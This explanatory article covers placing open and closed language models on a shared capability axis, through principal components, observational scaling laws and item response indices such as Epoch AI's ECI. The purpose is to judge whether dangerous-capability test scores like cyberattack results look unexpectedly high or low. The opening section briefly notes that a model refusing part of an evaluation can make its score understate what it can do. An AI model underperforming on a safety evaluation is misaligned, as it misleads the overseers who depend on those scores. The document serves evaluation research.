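# Placing open and closed AI models on one general-capability axis

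## Why a common capability scale is needed

Developers of large language models test them for skills that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or working with dangerous pathogens. The result, called a dangerous-capability score, is usually the percentage of tasks the model completed. Developers use these scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. Government institutes and outside firms also run their own tests.

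A percentage score on a capability test is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 30% on a cyberattack test. If models of similar general capability score 10%, the new one is unexpectedly good at attacking computers. If they score 50%, the 30% may understate what the model can do, for instance because the testers gave it poor tools or because it refused part of the work. Telling these cases apart requires an expected score, which is usually based on the model's general capability.

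Comparing open and closed AI models requires a general-capability axis, a scale that gives each model one number for how well it does across many different tests. The axis has to include both open-weight models, which anyone can run after downloading the trained parameters, and closed models, which are available only through the developer's service or a partner's.

### The three-step check

With such an axis in hand, the check on a reported score goes like this:

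1. Put every model on the axis, using its results on ordinary benchmarks (standard tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and so on).
2. Take a group of models that have both a position on the axis and a score on the dangerous-capability test, and fit a curve that gives the expected score at each position. This group is the calibration set.
3. Subtract the expected score from the observed one. The difference is the residual. A residual near zero means that the model did about as well as its general strength would suggest, and a large one in either direction calls for an explanation.

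The first two steps have a decent record on ordinary skills. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) computed capability measures as principal components (weighted sums) of scores on a few simple benchmarks. They fitted these measures to results on AgentBench, a set of tasks that require a model to act over many rounds. They left the best performers, GPT-4 and Claude 2, out of the fit and still predicted their scores accurately from much weaker models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a dangerous capability by forecasting scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

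### Why training compute cannot serve as the axis

Models within one family can be ranked well without benchmarks by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family, the main capability measure rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains).

But training compute figures are mostly missing for closed models. The standard estimate is six times a model's parameter count times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders can still estimate compute in other ways, but any error in the estimate would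 carry over into the residual.

Even full disclosure would not make compute a reliable guide to capability, because developers get very different amounts of capability from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and the 10th percentile. By their estimate of how much a tenfold increase in compute raises scores, a 41-fold difference would raise a score of 50% to roughly 78%.

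Across all 809 models in the same study, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and a calibration set has to handle a similarly ordinary mix of models. The best argument on the other side is also in this study, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They get that figure by decomposing the score of the top model in each period, Llama 2 70B early on and GPT-4.5 later. Compute at the top grew nearly 5,000-fold in between, a range so wide that the effect of scale outweighs everything else.

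The order has also reversed in one well-known case. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 outperformed it on useful tasks like coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stage of training, where extra compute then brought larger gains. Epoch AI also points out that training compute is hard to define. If a large model writes training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

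Pimpale and colleagues compared several predictors of benchmark scores on 38 models and six benchmarks, each time using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. Predictions based on compute were off by about 10 percentage points (a root-mean-square error of 0.102). Those based on the first principal component of the other benchmarks were off by about 7 points, and those based on a rating built from users' votes between pairs of answers were off by 8. Release date was the least accurate predictor, with an error of nearly 15 points.

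### Why one benchmark cannot serve

Even if benchmark results measure capability better than compute does, a single benchmark has too limited a range to serve as the common axis. Epoch AI explains that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%. Only models that score in between can be compared, and models improve so fast that they don't stay in that range for long.

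A benchmark is saturated when strong models all score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. Saturation is common, although how common depends a good deal on the measure. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) took the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores on each of 60 benchmarks and divided it by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. They converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level they class as high or very high saturation.

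That count is less certain than it looks because it depends on how saturation is measured. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of test questions with its square root to keep very large tests from dominating, but this inflates the chance error. For a test of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89%, their index is 0.85 with the square root and 0.005 with the full count. When they used the full count on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed. Their index also rises when the top models bunch together at a low score, which they call stagnation and which a better generation of models may end. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses a cruder rule, under which a benchmark is saturated if the top model leads the median model by less than 5% of the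 score range.

Hiding the test questions does not seem to help much either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, though only four of the benchmarks they studied were private. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that tests intended to stay challenging for years now saturate within months.

A single benchmark also covers a narrow subject, and developers work on different subjects. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted one capability number per model across 38 benchmarks, then looked at where it predicted scores poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat the prediction and several Claude models fell short. If SWE-bench Verified were the axis, Claude models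 would be placed too high, and their scores on a biology test would then look suspiciously low.

The last difficulty is that models rarely have scores on the same benchmarks. The score matrix, the table of models by benchmarks used to estimate an axis, is usually mostly empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the cells were empty, even after they had dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The gaps are also not random. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the strongest models score close to the maximum. It is reasonable to leave out a saturated test, but a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or because the model would score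 poorly.

### A worked example

The table below uses invented data. Models A to D are open-weight and form the calibration set, and E is the new closed model that scored 30%. Benchmark P is the easiest and S the hardest.

| Model | P | Q | R | S | Average of filled cells | Cyberattack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 27% | – | – | 50% | 4% |
| B | 88% | 50% | 27% | – | 55% | 7% |
| C | 95% | 73% | – | – | 84% | 26% |
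| D | – | 95% | 88% | 50% | 78% | 68% |
| E | – | – | 73% | 27% | 50% | 30% |

Averaging the filled cells can misrank models that took different tests. C has the highest average because its two results come from the two easiest tests, but D beat it 95% to 73% on Q, the only benchmark they share. The new model E ties with A for the lowest average, although E scored 73% on a test where B scored 27%, and B beat A on every test they share.

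A better method compares models only where they overlap. For this, percentages are an awkward unit, because they bunch up near the ends: going from 95% to 98% removes more than half of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 53% removes very few. The usual remedy is the logit, or log-odds, of a score p (written as a fraction):

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and scores of 73%, 88% and 95% have logits of about 1, 2 and 3. Below one half the values are negative, so 27% gives about −1. The inverse function is the sigmoid, which turns any number x back into a score between 0 and 1 and has the shape of a flattened S:

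σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit, which is appropriate because such a score is not enough to determine how weak or strong the model is.

If one unit of capability adds one unit of log-odds on every benchmark and A is set at 0, then B is at 1, because it lies one unit above A on both P and Q. C lies about one unit above B on the same two tests, which puts it at about 2. D lies about three units above B on Q and R, which puts it at about 4. E lies one unit below D on R and S, which puts it at about 3. Item response models, which estimate capability and test difficulty together, do this for thousands of scores at once and can let the log-odds gained per unit of capability vary from test to test.

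The second step of the check is a straight line through the logits of the cyberattack scores of A to D. Least squares gives

logit(expected score) = −3.30 + 1.02 × position

which is a sigmoid curve when drawn in percentages. At E's position of 3 the line gives −0.24, and the sigmoid turns that into 44%. E scored 30%, so its residual is −14 percentage points. None of the calibration models lies more than 4 points from the curve.

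Four calibration models are too few to tell whether −14 is a large difference. The standard 95% prediction interval for a model at E's position runs from 16% to 77%, and 30% is well inside it. Real applications need many more models.

The choice of axis matters even more here than the number of models. If the same regression uses the average of filled cells as its axis, E sits level with A, the expected score falls to 5%, and the residual becomes +25. The same 30% then looks alarmingly high instead of somewhat low, only because of which cells happened to be empty.

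### Test conditions and open-weight models

The example also assumes that the testers treated all five models alike. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, token budget and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and its effect can be larger than the residual of interest. With a simple set of tools, Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public set-up known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2%.

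This is largely why open-weight models matter for judging closed ones. Outside testers who hold the weights can run the same version as often as they need, with whatever tools and budgets they choose, and the developer can't change the model or add a filter between runs. Ruan and colleagues built their main score matrix from 77 open models, and less than 1% of its cells were missing. Outsiders now test open models for cyberattack skills too. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports three sets of tests that the security firm ran on its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its cyber capabilities similar to those of the closed Claude Opus 4.6. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the monitoring, classifiers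 and user bans that come with closed models depend on the developer's control over access.

Open-weight models often supply the calibration set, but they don't reach as far up the capability axis as the newest closed models. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that the leading open-weight models match the cyber performance closed models had four to seven months earlier. The expected score for a new closed model may therefore require extrapolating the curve beyond the most capable open-weight model tested.

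## Principal components of benchmark scores

When every model has a score on every benchmark, principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to combine the scores into one number. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. If strong models do well on nearly every benchmark and weak models do badly, this sum puts the strong models at one end and the weak ones at the other.

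### A two-benchmark example

The benchmark scores in this table are from Ruan and colleagues' data, rounded to whole percentages. All five models are open-weight. MMLU tests general knowledge, and HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs.

| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 26% | 12% | −34 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 44% | 13% | −20 | −6 |
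| CodeLlama-34B | 55% | 48% | 11 | 13 |
| Llama-2-70B | 70% | 30% | 11 | −11 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79% | 52% | 32 | 0 |

The calculation starts by subtracting each benchmark's average, 54.8 for MMLU and 31.0 for HumanEval. The variance of what remains is 441 for MMLU and 354 for HumanEval. The covariance, which is positive when the two scores rise together, is 310. PCA then picks the two weights that give the weighted sum the largest possible variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise one could raise the variance just by making the weights bigger. The solution (the leading eigenvector of the table of variances and covariances) is

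first component = 0.75 × (MMLU − 54.8) + 0.66 × (HumanEval − 31.0)

For Llama-3-70B, this gives 0.75 × 24.2 + 0.66 × 21, or about 32. The first component has a variance of 710, out of a total of 795 for the two benchmarks, so a single number per model keeps 89% of the variation in the table. The second component, with weights of −0.66 and 0.75, accounts for the other 11%.

CodeLlama-34B, a Llama 2 model with extra training on code, scores the same as Llama-2-70B on the first component, although CodeLlama is much better at programming and Llama-2-70B has much more knowledge. Only the second component separates them. If the first component were used as the axis for a cyberattack test, both models would get the same expected score, and CodeLlama's actual score might then look suspiciously high.

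Ruan and colleagues only subtract the averages, as above. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also divides each benchmark by its standard deviation, which is the more common practice when tests have different spreads. Without that step, a benchmark with widely spread scores gets more weight than one with closely grouped scores. In this example the choice hardly matters, because the two spreads are similar.

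### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues built a forecasting method on PCA, which they call observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law relates performance directly to training compute, and it holds only for models that share a training recipe. They put a small set of capabilities in between, so that models from many developers can share one law:

B(i, m) ≈ γ(i) · S(m)

S(m) ≈ θ(f) × log C(m) + ν(f)

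logit E(m) ≈ β · S(m) + α

In the first equation, B(i, m) is the error rate of model m on benchmark i, and S(m) is a short list of capability numbers for that model. Each error rate is a weighted sum of the same few capabilities, with weights γ(i), and PCA estimates both the weights and the capabilities.

The second equation relates capabilities to training compute, C(m), within a model family f, such as the Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family has its own slope θ and starting point ν, since developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

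The third equation predicts the error rate E on another task. Its weights β and constant α are the same for every model family, so two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on that task, no matter who trained them. Anyone who compares a closed model with a curve fitted to open-weight models relies on the same assumption.

The fitting goes as follows:

1. Fill any empty cells in the score matrix. Start with the benchmark's average, run PCA, replace the filled values with the ones that the first component implies, and repeat until they stop changing.
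2. Rescale the error on the further task so that it runs from 0 to 1.
3. Run PCA on the filled matrix and keep the first three components as S.
4. Fit E ≈ h × σ(β · S + α) by least squares. The factor h, which must lie between 0.8 and 1, allows for models that get some answers right by guessing. In most of the fits it came out as 1.
5. If a compute-like scale is wanted, relate the fitted value β · S + α to log compute within one reference family and convert every model to that family's compute.

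When some models are held back for testing, steps 1 and 3 use only the remaining models, so that the test models cannot influence the components.

The main data set, from 2024, contained 77 open base models (models not trained to follow instructions) from 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

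For most tests of the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and used it to predict the scores of the 30 trained with more. They chose tasks such as unscrambling words, on which models seem to go suddenly from near-random to good performance. With enough models in between, the jump was a steep but smooth sigmoid, and the components predicted it better than training compute did.

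They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the sudden tasks held up. Those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, were somewhat inaccurate when models had to answer without reasoning step by step, but still better than predictions from compute. This is good evidence against overfitting, though the newer models were all released within a few months.

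These results use three principal-component scores per model. In their robustness checks, Ruan and colleagues report that using more than two components gave better predictions than using compute, and that three worked most reliably. The comparison by Pimpale and colleagues is more relevant to a single axis, because their 7-point error came from the first component alone.

Ruan and colleagues looked for model families that would keep the expected prediction error low, using only the models' positions on the components. Twelve of the 47 smaller models, chosen this way, gave nearly the same curves as all 47. Random selections did much worse, so a calibration set should be varied as well as large. For future studies that can test twelve models of any size, they recommend the Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon families, which include strong models, weak ones and programming specialists.

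### How closed models came in

The second equation can't be used for GPT-4 and Claude 2 because their training compute is not public. But the first and third need only benchmark scores, so Ruan and colleagues could predict the two models' AgentBench results. They ran PCA on a separate set of instruction-tuned models, including closed ones, and held out the top 10% on each test. The method also worked for GPT-4 on AgentBoard, a similar collection of tasks. HumanEval had the largest weight for both tests. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the curve somewhat underestimated the strongest models.

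The scores for closed models came from less uniform sources than those for open models. The standard software for several of these benchmarks needs the probability a model gives to each answer, which the closed models' interfaces did not provide. Ruan and colleagues therefore took most of the scores from the developers' documents and ran only HumanEval themselves. The Claude models had no scores on HellaSwag or Winogrande, two common-sense tests, so the researchers used PCA to estimate the missing scores.

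The difference in testing may well be visible in the scores. GPT-3.5 scores 70% on MMLU, against 72% for the open-weight DeepSeek 67B chat model, yet it is 17 points ahead on ARC-C, a set of school science questions. If part of that lead comes from how OpenAI ran the test, it moves GPT-3.5 up the axis without any difference in capability.

### Llama-2-equivalent compute

Component scores have no natural unit. To make them easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert the fitted value for a task, P = β · S + α, into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well. Within the Llama 2 family they fit the straight line P = w × log C + b, then solve it for C:

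log(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

Closed models can have an equivalent compute too, because P depends only on benchmark scores.

The published formula for GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning has w = 2.04 and b = −5.53, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations and logarithms to base 10. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, has a P of 0.81 on this task, so its expected accuracy is σ(0.81), or 69%. Its equivalent compute is 10 to the power (0.81 + 5.53) / 2.04, or about 1,280 units. Microsoft trained it with about 23 units, not counting the compute used to generate its training data.

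The same calculation for a second task gives quite different values:

| Model | Own training compute | Equivalent on GSM8K | Equivalent on two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 23 | 1,280 | 270 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 514 | 390 | 1,220 |

Phi-2 is far ahead on the maths problems and far behind on multiplication. The order reverses because β differs by task. The multiplication formula gives heavy weight to HumanEval and to a multilingual test where Phi-2 is weak. Llama-2-equivalent compute is therefore a prediction for one task converted into different units, even though it looks like a general scale. Values above 840 units are also extrapolated, since Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, used 840.

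### How much the first component explains

Others had already found that a few dimensions account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. According to Ruan and colleagues, Ilić's *Unveiling the general intelligence factor in language models* (2023) found one factor that explained 85% of the performance on two public leaderboards. Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three that together accounted for 82%. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that these three were reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and that the data covered 29 models and 27 tasks.

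These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first component's share of the variance depends on which benchmarks and models are in the table. With two benchmarks, the share is always at least half, even if the tests have nothing in common, while with 27 unrelated tests it could be as low as 4%. Including near-duplicate tests raises the share, as does including both tiny and very large models, because scores on all the tests rise together across that range.

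Zeng and Papailiopoulos show how much the first component's share of the variance can vary within a single collection of scores. They ran the analysis on blocks of their matrix without empty cells. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance with 4 benchmarks and 42 models, and 78% with 7 benchmarks and 11 models. With 13 benchmarks it again accounted for 90%, but only 6 models had taken all 13, and 6 models can differ in at most 5 independent directions. Published figures also differ for a later study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, for which Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85% and Krakauer gives 66%.

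Release dates also affect the first component's share of the variance. Krakauer compared 19 models on five benchmarks and found a share of 90%, which fell to 77% after he removed each benchmark's trend over release dates. Part of the first component therefore reflects newer models being better at everything, but most of it remains among models of similar age. The share was 92% for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for four released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Krakauer notes that four models are too few to establish a decline.

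For an axis, the weights matter more than the share of variance explained, and they look steadier. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, the largest change came from adding DeepSeek V3, which rotated the first component by only 6.4 degrees. The final weights ranged from 0.44 to 0.46, and equal weights would be 0.447. So when no scores are missing, a plain average of standardised scores ranks models in almost the same order as the first component. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) ranks six recent systems by an equal-weight average of four capability scores. This ranking matches the order of their best results on a set of physical tasks, though six systems are weak evidence.

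Kearns (2025) raises a more basic objection in his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He argues that the leading component is mostly a proxy for model size, and that PCA treats measurement error as capability. His own model separates capability from measurement error and lets size influence capabilities. On public leaderboard data, it predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

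The overlap with size is not much of a problem here, since the axis only has to express overall strength. The weaker predictions for new benchmarks are more serious, because the axis is meant to predict results on dangerous-capability tests, which are normally outside the set of benchmarks that defines it.

### Missing scores

Ruan and colleagues had almost no missing scores in their main matrix. When more scores are missing, filling them in can change the result considerably. Suppose CodeLlama-34B in the first example had no HumanEval score. The procedure would start from the other four models' average and settle at 27%, while the true score is 48%. The model's MMLU score is close to average, so the first component implies an average HumanEval score too.

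CodeLlama-34B then drops from 11 to about 0 on the axis, while Llama-2-70B rises to 14. The first component's share of the variance rises from 89% to 96% because the filled-in value is calculated to fit that component perfectly. The missing score therefore hides CodeLlama-34B's speciality and makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

The most direct test on recent models comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Their May 2026 matrix covers 84 models, including 35 open-weight and 47 closed ones, and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. They repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. Ruan and colleagues' method had a median error of 5.9 percentage points when its components came from the eight best-filled benchmarks, and 12.2 points when they came from the whole matrix with its missing scores filled in. The whole-matrix version did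 worse than using no capability measure and simply predicting each benchmark's average for every model, which gives an error of about 10 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own method, BenchPress, had an error of 4.6 points. It works with logits and predicts each score from an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a two-factor correction. It fits these to the known scores alone, so the missing scores don't have to be filled in first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested it on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each time using only older models for the fit. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model and 4.8 with five. A few scores can therefore place a new model reasonably well, whether its weights are open or closed.

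Observational scaling laws may still be the better method for a new frontier model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider them better suited to cases where a model is stronger than everything in the matrix and has to be predicted from weaker models alone. A closed model compared with open-weight ones is often in that position. Researchers also still use the method when they can run the tests themselves. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) applies it to base models to forecast how useful they will be to social scientists.

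### Saturated benchmarks

A component is a weighted sum of percentages, so it has a maximum. In the two-benchmark example, that maximum is 79, which a model would reach by scoring 100% on both tests. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component kept rising smoothly over about five orders of magnitude of compute, a much wider range than any single benchmark covers. The component keeps rising because some benchmarks start to separate models where others stop, but it flattens once scores on all of them are near the maximum.

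This also limits the first two of their equations. In the first, a benchmark's error is a weighted sum of capabilities, and it can't fall below zero. In the second, capabilities rise without end as compute grows. Both equations can therefore hold only in a middle range. GPT-4 was already near the edge of that range in their data, with 96% on ARC-C and 95% on HellaSwag.

Krakauer measures a benchmark's usefulness by the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time. This is close to zero for a saturated test, which may still have a large weight because its scores varied in earlier years. On his five-benchmark axis, the closed o1-preview and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 tie for first. They may be equally capable, but the five benchmarks include MMLU and GSM8K, on which strong models score too close to the maximum to differ much.

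Harder benchmarks separate the top models' scores again. But most older models have never been tested on them, which brings back the empty cells, and many of those that are tested will score close to zero.

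## Item response indices

Principal component analysis needs a score in every cell of the matrix, but an item response model can work with whatever scores exist. Test designers developed item response models to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI and CAISI both publish item response indices that cover open-weight and closed models.

### The equation

An item response model assumes that the log-odds of a benchmark score rise in a straight line with capability:

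logit(expected score) = α × (C − D)

C is the model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, the log-odds that a model gains per unit of capability. Applying the sigmoid to both sides gives the item response equation:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of σ(0), or 50%. Benchmarks on the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

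A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model with capability C solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(C − δ). If every task has difficulty 0, a model at C = 0 scores 50% and a model at C = 1 scores 73%. If half the tasks have difficulty −2 and half have +2, the model at C = 0 still scores 50%, but the model at C = 1 scores only 61%. The benchmark then has a slope of about 0.45, although each task has a slope of 1.

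Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
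| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is much better at separating models near ECI 145, where one ECI point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points, compared with 2 on WeirdML. WeirdML is better between ECI 165 and 170, where its expected score rises by 5 points. The expected score on ARC-AGI rises by only 1 point over that range, where models already score 98% or more.

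### Comparing models that took different tests

Models A and E in the first worked example shared no benchmark, but they could be compared through the models between them. The same kind of link also shows how difficult each test is. In this smaller invented example, only Y was run on both tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | – |
| Y | 73% | 27% |
| Z | – | 50% |

Assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1.

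1. On the easy test Y has a logit of 1 and X has −1, so Y is 2 units more capable than X.
2. On the hard test Z has a logit of 0 and Y has −1, so Z is 1 unit more capable than Y.
3. Z is therefore 3 units more capable than X.

If the easy test has difficulty 0, then X is at −1, Y at 1 and Z at 2, and the hard test has difficulty 2. The equation also gives the missing scores. X would get σ(−3), or 5%, on the hard test, and Z would get σ(2), or 88%, on the easy one.

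The hard test's difficulty and Z's position both depend on Y. Suppose the testers had given Y better tools for the hard test and Y had scored 50% instead of 27%. The hard test would then have difficulty 1, and Z would fall from 2 to 1, level with Y, even though Z's own result had not changed. With many linking models, such errors partly cancel out.

The assumption about slopes also matters. If the hard test had a slope of 0.5, a logit of −1 would put Y 2 units below its difficulty, and Z would be 2 units above Y instead of 1. The four scores in the table aren't enough to determine which slope is right, but scores from a second model that took both tests could be. If that model scored 88% on the easy test (a logit of 2) and 38% on the hard one (a logit of −0.5), it would be 1 log-odds unit ahead of Y on the easy test but only half a unit ahead on the hard one, so the hard test's slope would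 be half the easy test's.

Weak links between benchmarks are a practical problem. According to the third-party reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though the two indices share a name and a formula.

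### Fixing the zero and the unit

Benchmark scores determine only differences in capability, and even those only up to a choice of unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty in the example above would put X at 9, Y at 11 and Z at 12, but the expected scores would stay the same because the equation uses only C − D. This is called the shift indeterminacy. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all slopes by 10 would also leave the expected scores unchanged, which is called the stretch indeterminacy.

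To compare one fit with another, someone has to fix two numbers by decree. In the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues used a benchmark as the anchor, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) came out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index has two models as anchors instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes the conversion

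ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 in the paper, which converts to 125 on the ECI scale. WinoGrande's difficulty of 0 becomes 87, and its slope of 1 becomes 0.042 per ECI point.

The anchors give the scale convenient numbers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, equal differences on the ECI should represent equal steps in capability, but a single value means nothing by itself. A ten-point increase in ECI multiplies a model's odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML.

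### The Epoch Capabilities Index as first published

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to their 1,324 scores by least squares, choosing the 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes that minimised the sum of squared gaps between actual and expected scores. They added a mild penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularisation with a strength of 0.1). Without such a penalty, the capability estimate for a model that scores 0% on everything would drift towards minus infinity.

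After the two anchoring choices, 253 unknowns remain, with about five scores for each. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, which used consistent set-ups, and the rest from outside sources that often tested different models with different tools.

The equation fitted benchmarks with many scores fairly well. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These values were calculated on the same scores used to fit the equation, so they don't measure how well the index predicts results on a new test.

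### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a distribution of plausible values for each unknown. Epoch AI publishes the mean of that distribution as the model's ECI, along with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or training compute.

The new version also treats noise differently. Least squares counts a miss of 5 percentage points the same anywhere on the scale. The Bayesian version assumes that actual scores scatter around the expected score μ in a beta distribution, which never goes below 0 or above 1, with

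standard deviation = 2 × s × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here s is the benchmark's own noise level, which Epoch AI estimates from the data. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% and 3.4 points at 97%. A 5-point miss is therefore half a standard deviation at 50% and about 1.5 at 97%, so scores near 0% or 100% carry more weight than before. Since a beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, Epoch AI moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999.

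The fit starts from wide, flat priors (assumptions made before seeing the data) for capability and difficulty. For slopes and noise levels, Epoch AI infers typical values from all the benchmarks, which restrains the estimates for benchmarks with few results.

The entry rule has also become stricter. A model used to need results on at least four benchmarks. Now at least four of its scores must lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation, although a model that qualifies keeps all its scores. A model with ten results, seven of them above 90%, would have qualified for the old index but not the new one.

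### How far published scores have moved

Epoch AI seems to have switched to the Bayesian fit after 1 September 2026. Its analysis of the index data from that date still used intervals from 500 bootstrap samples (refits on randomly resampled data). Epoch AI's description of the Bayesian method doesn't compare old and new scores, so the effect of the switch can't be isolated.

Earlier movements can be checked, by converting the values in Ho and colleagues' paper with the formula above:

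| Model | 2025 paper, converted to ECI | Index on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The paper lists 15 example models besides the two anchors. Ten of them moved by a point or less, and Claude Opus 4 moved the most, by 2.3 points. The scores were stable given that the index gained dozens of models in the meantime. But a 2.3-point change would shift the expected score by about 12 percentage points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, for a model near the test's difficulty.

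Some changes in ECI scores come from new data alone. Epoch AI refits the whole index each time, so new test results for other models can change a model's score. Other changes come from redefining what counts as a model. The early index scored each reasoning setting separately, but the news site Aigazine reports that Epoch AI then switched to one score per model, based on its strongest result across settings. GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 142.0 at medium effort in the early data and 145.9 as a single model in September 2026. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose scores have risen most since the paper, were both listed in the early data with a particular thinking budget.

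Anyone who relates the ECI to dangerous-capability scores should therefore use ECI values from a single edition. Adding a new model's Bayesian ECI to a curve fitted on the September values would mix two scales that agree only at the anchors.

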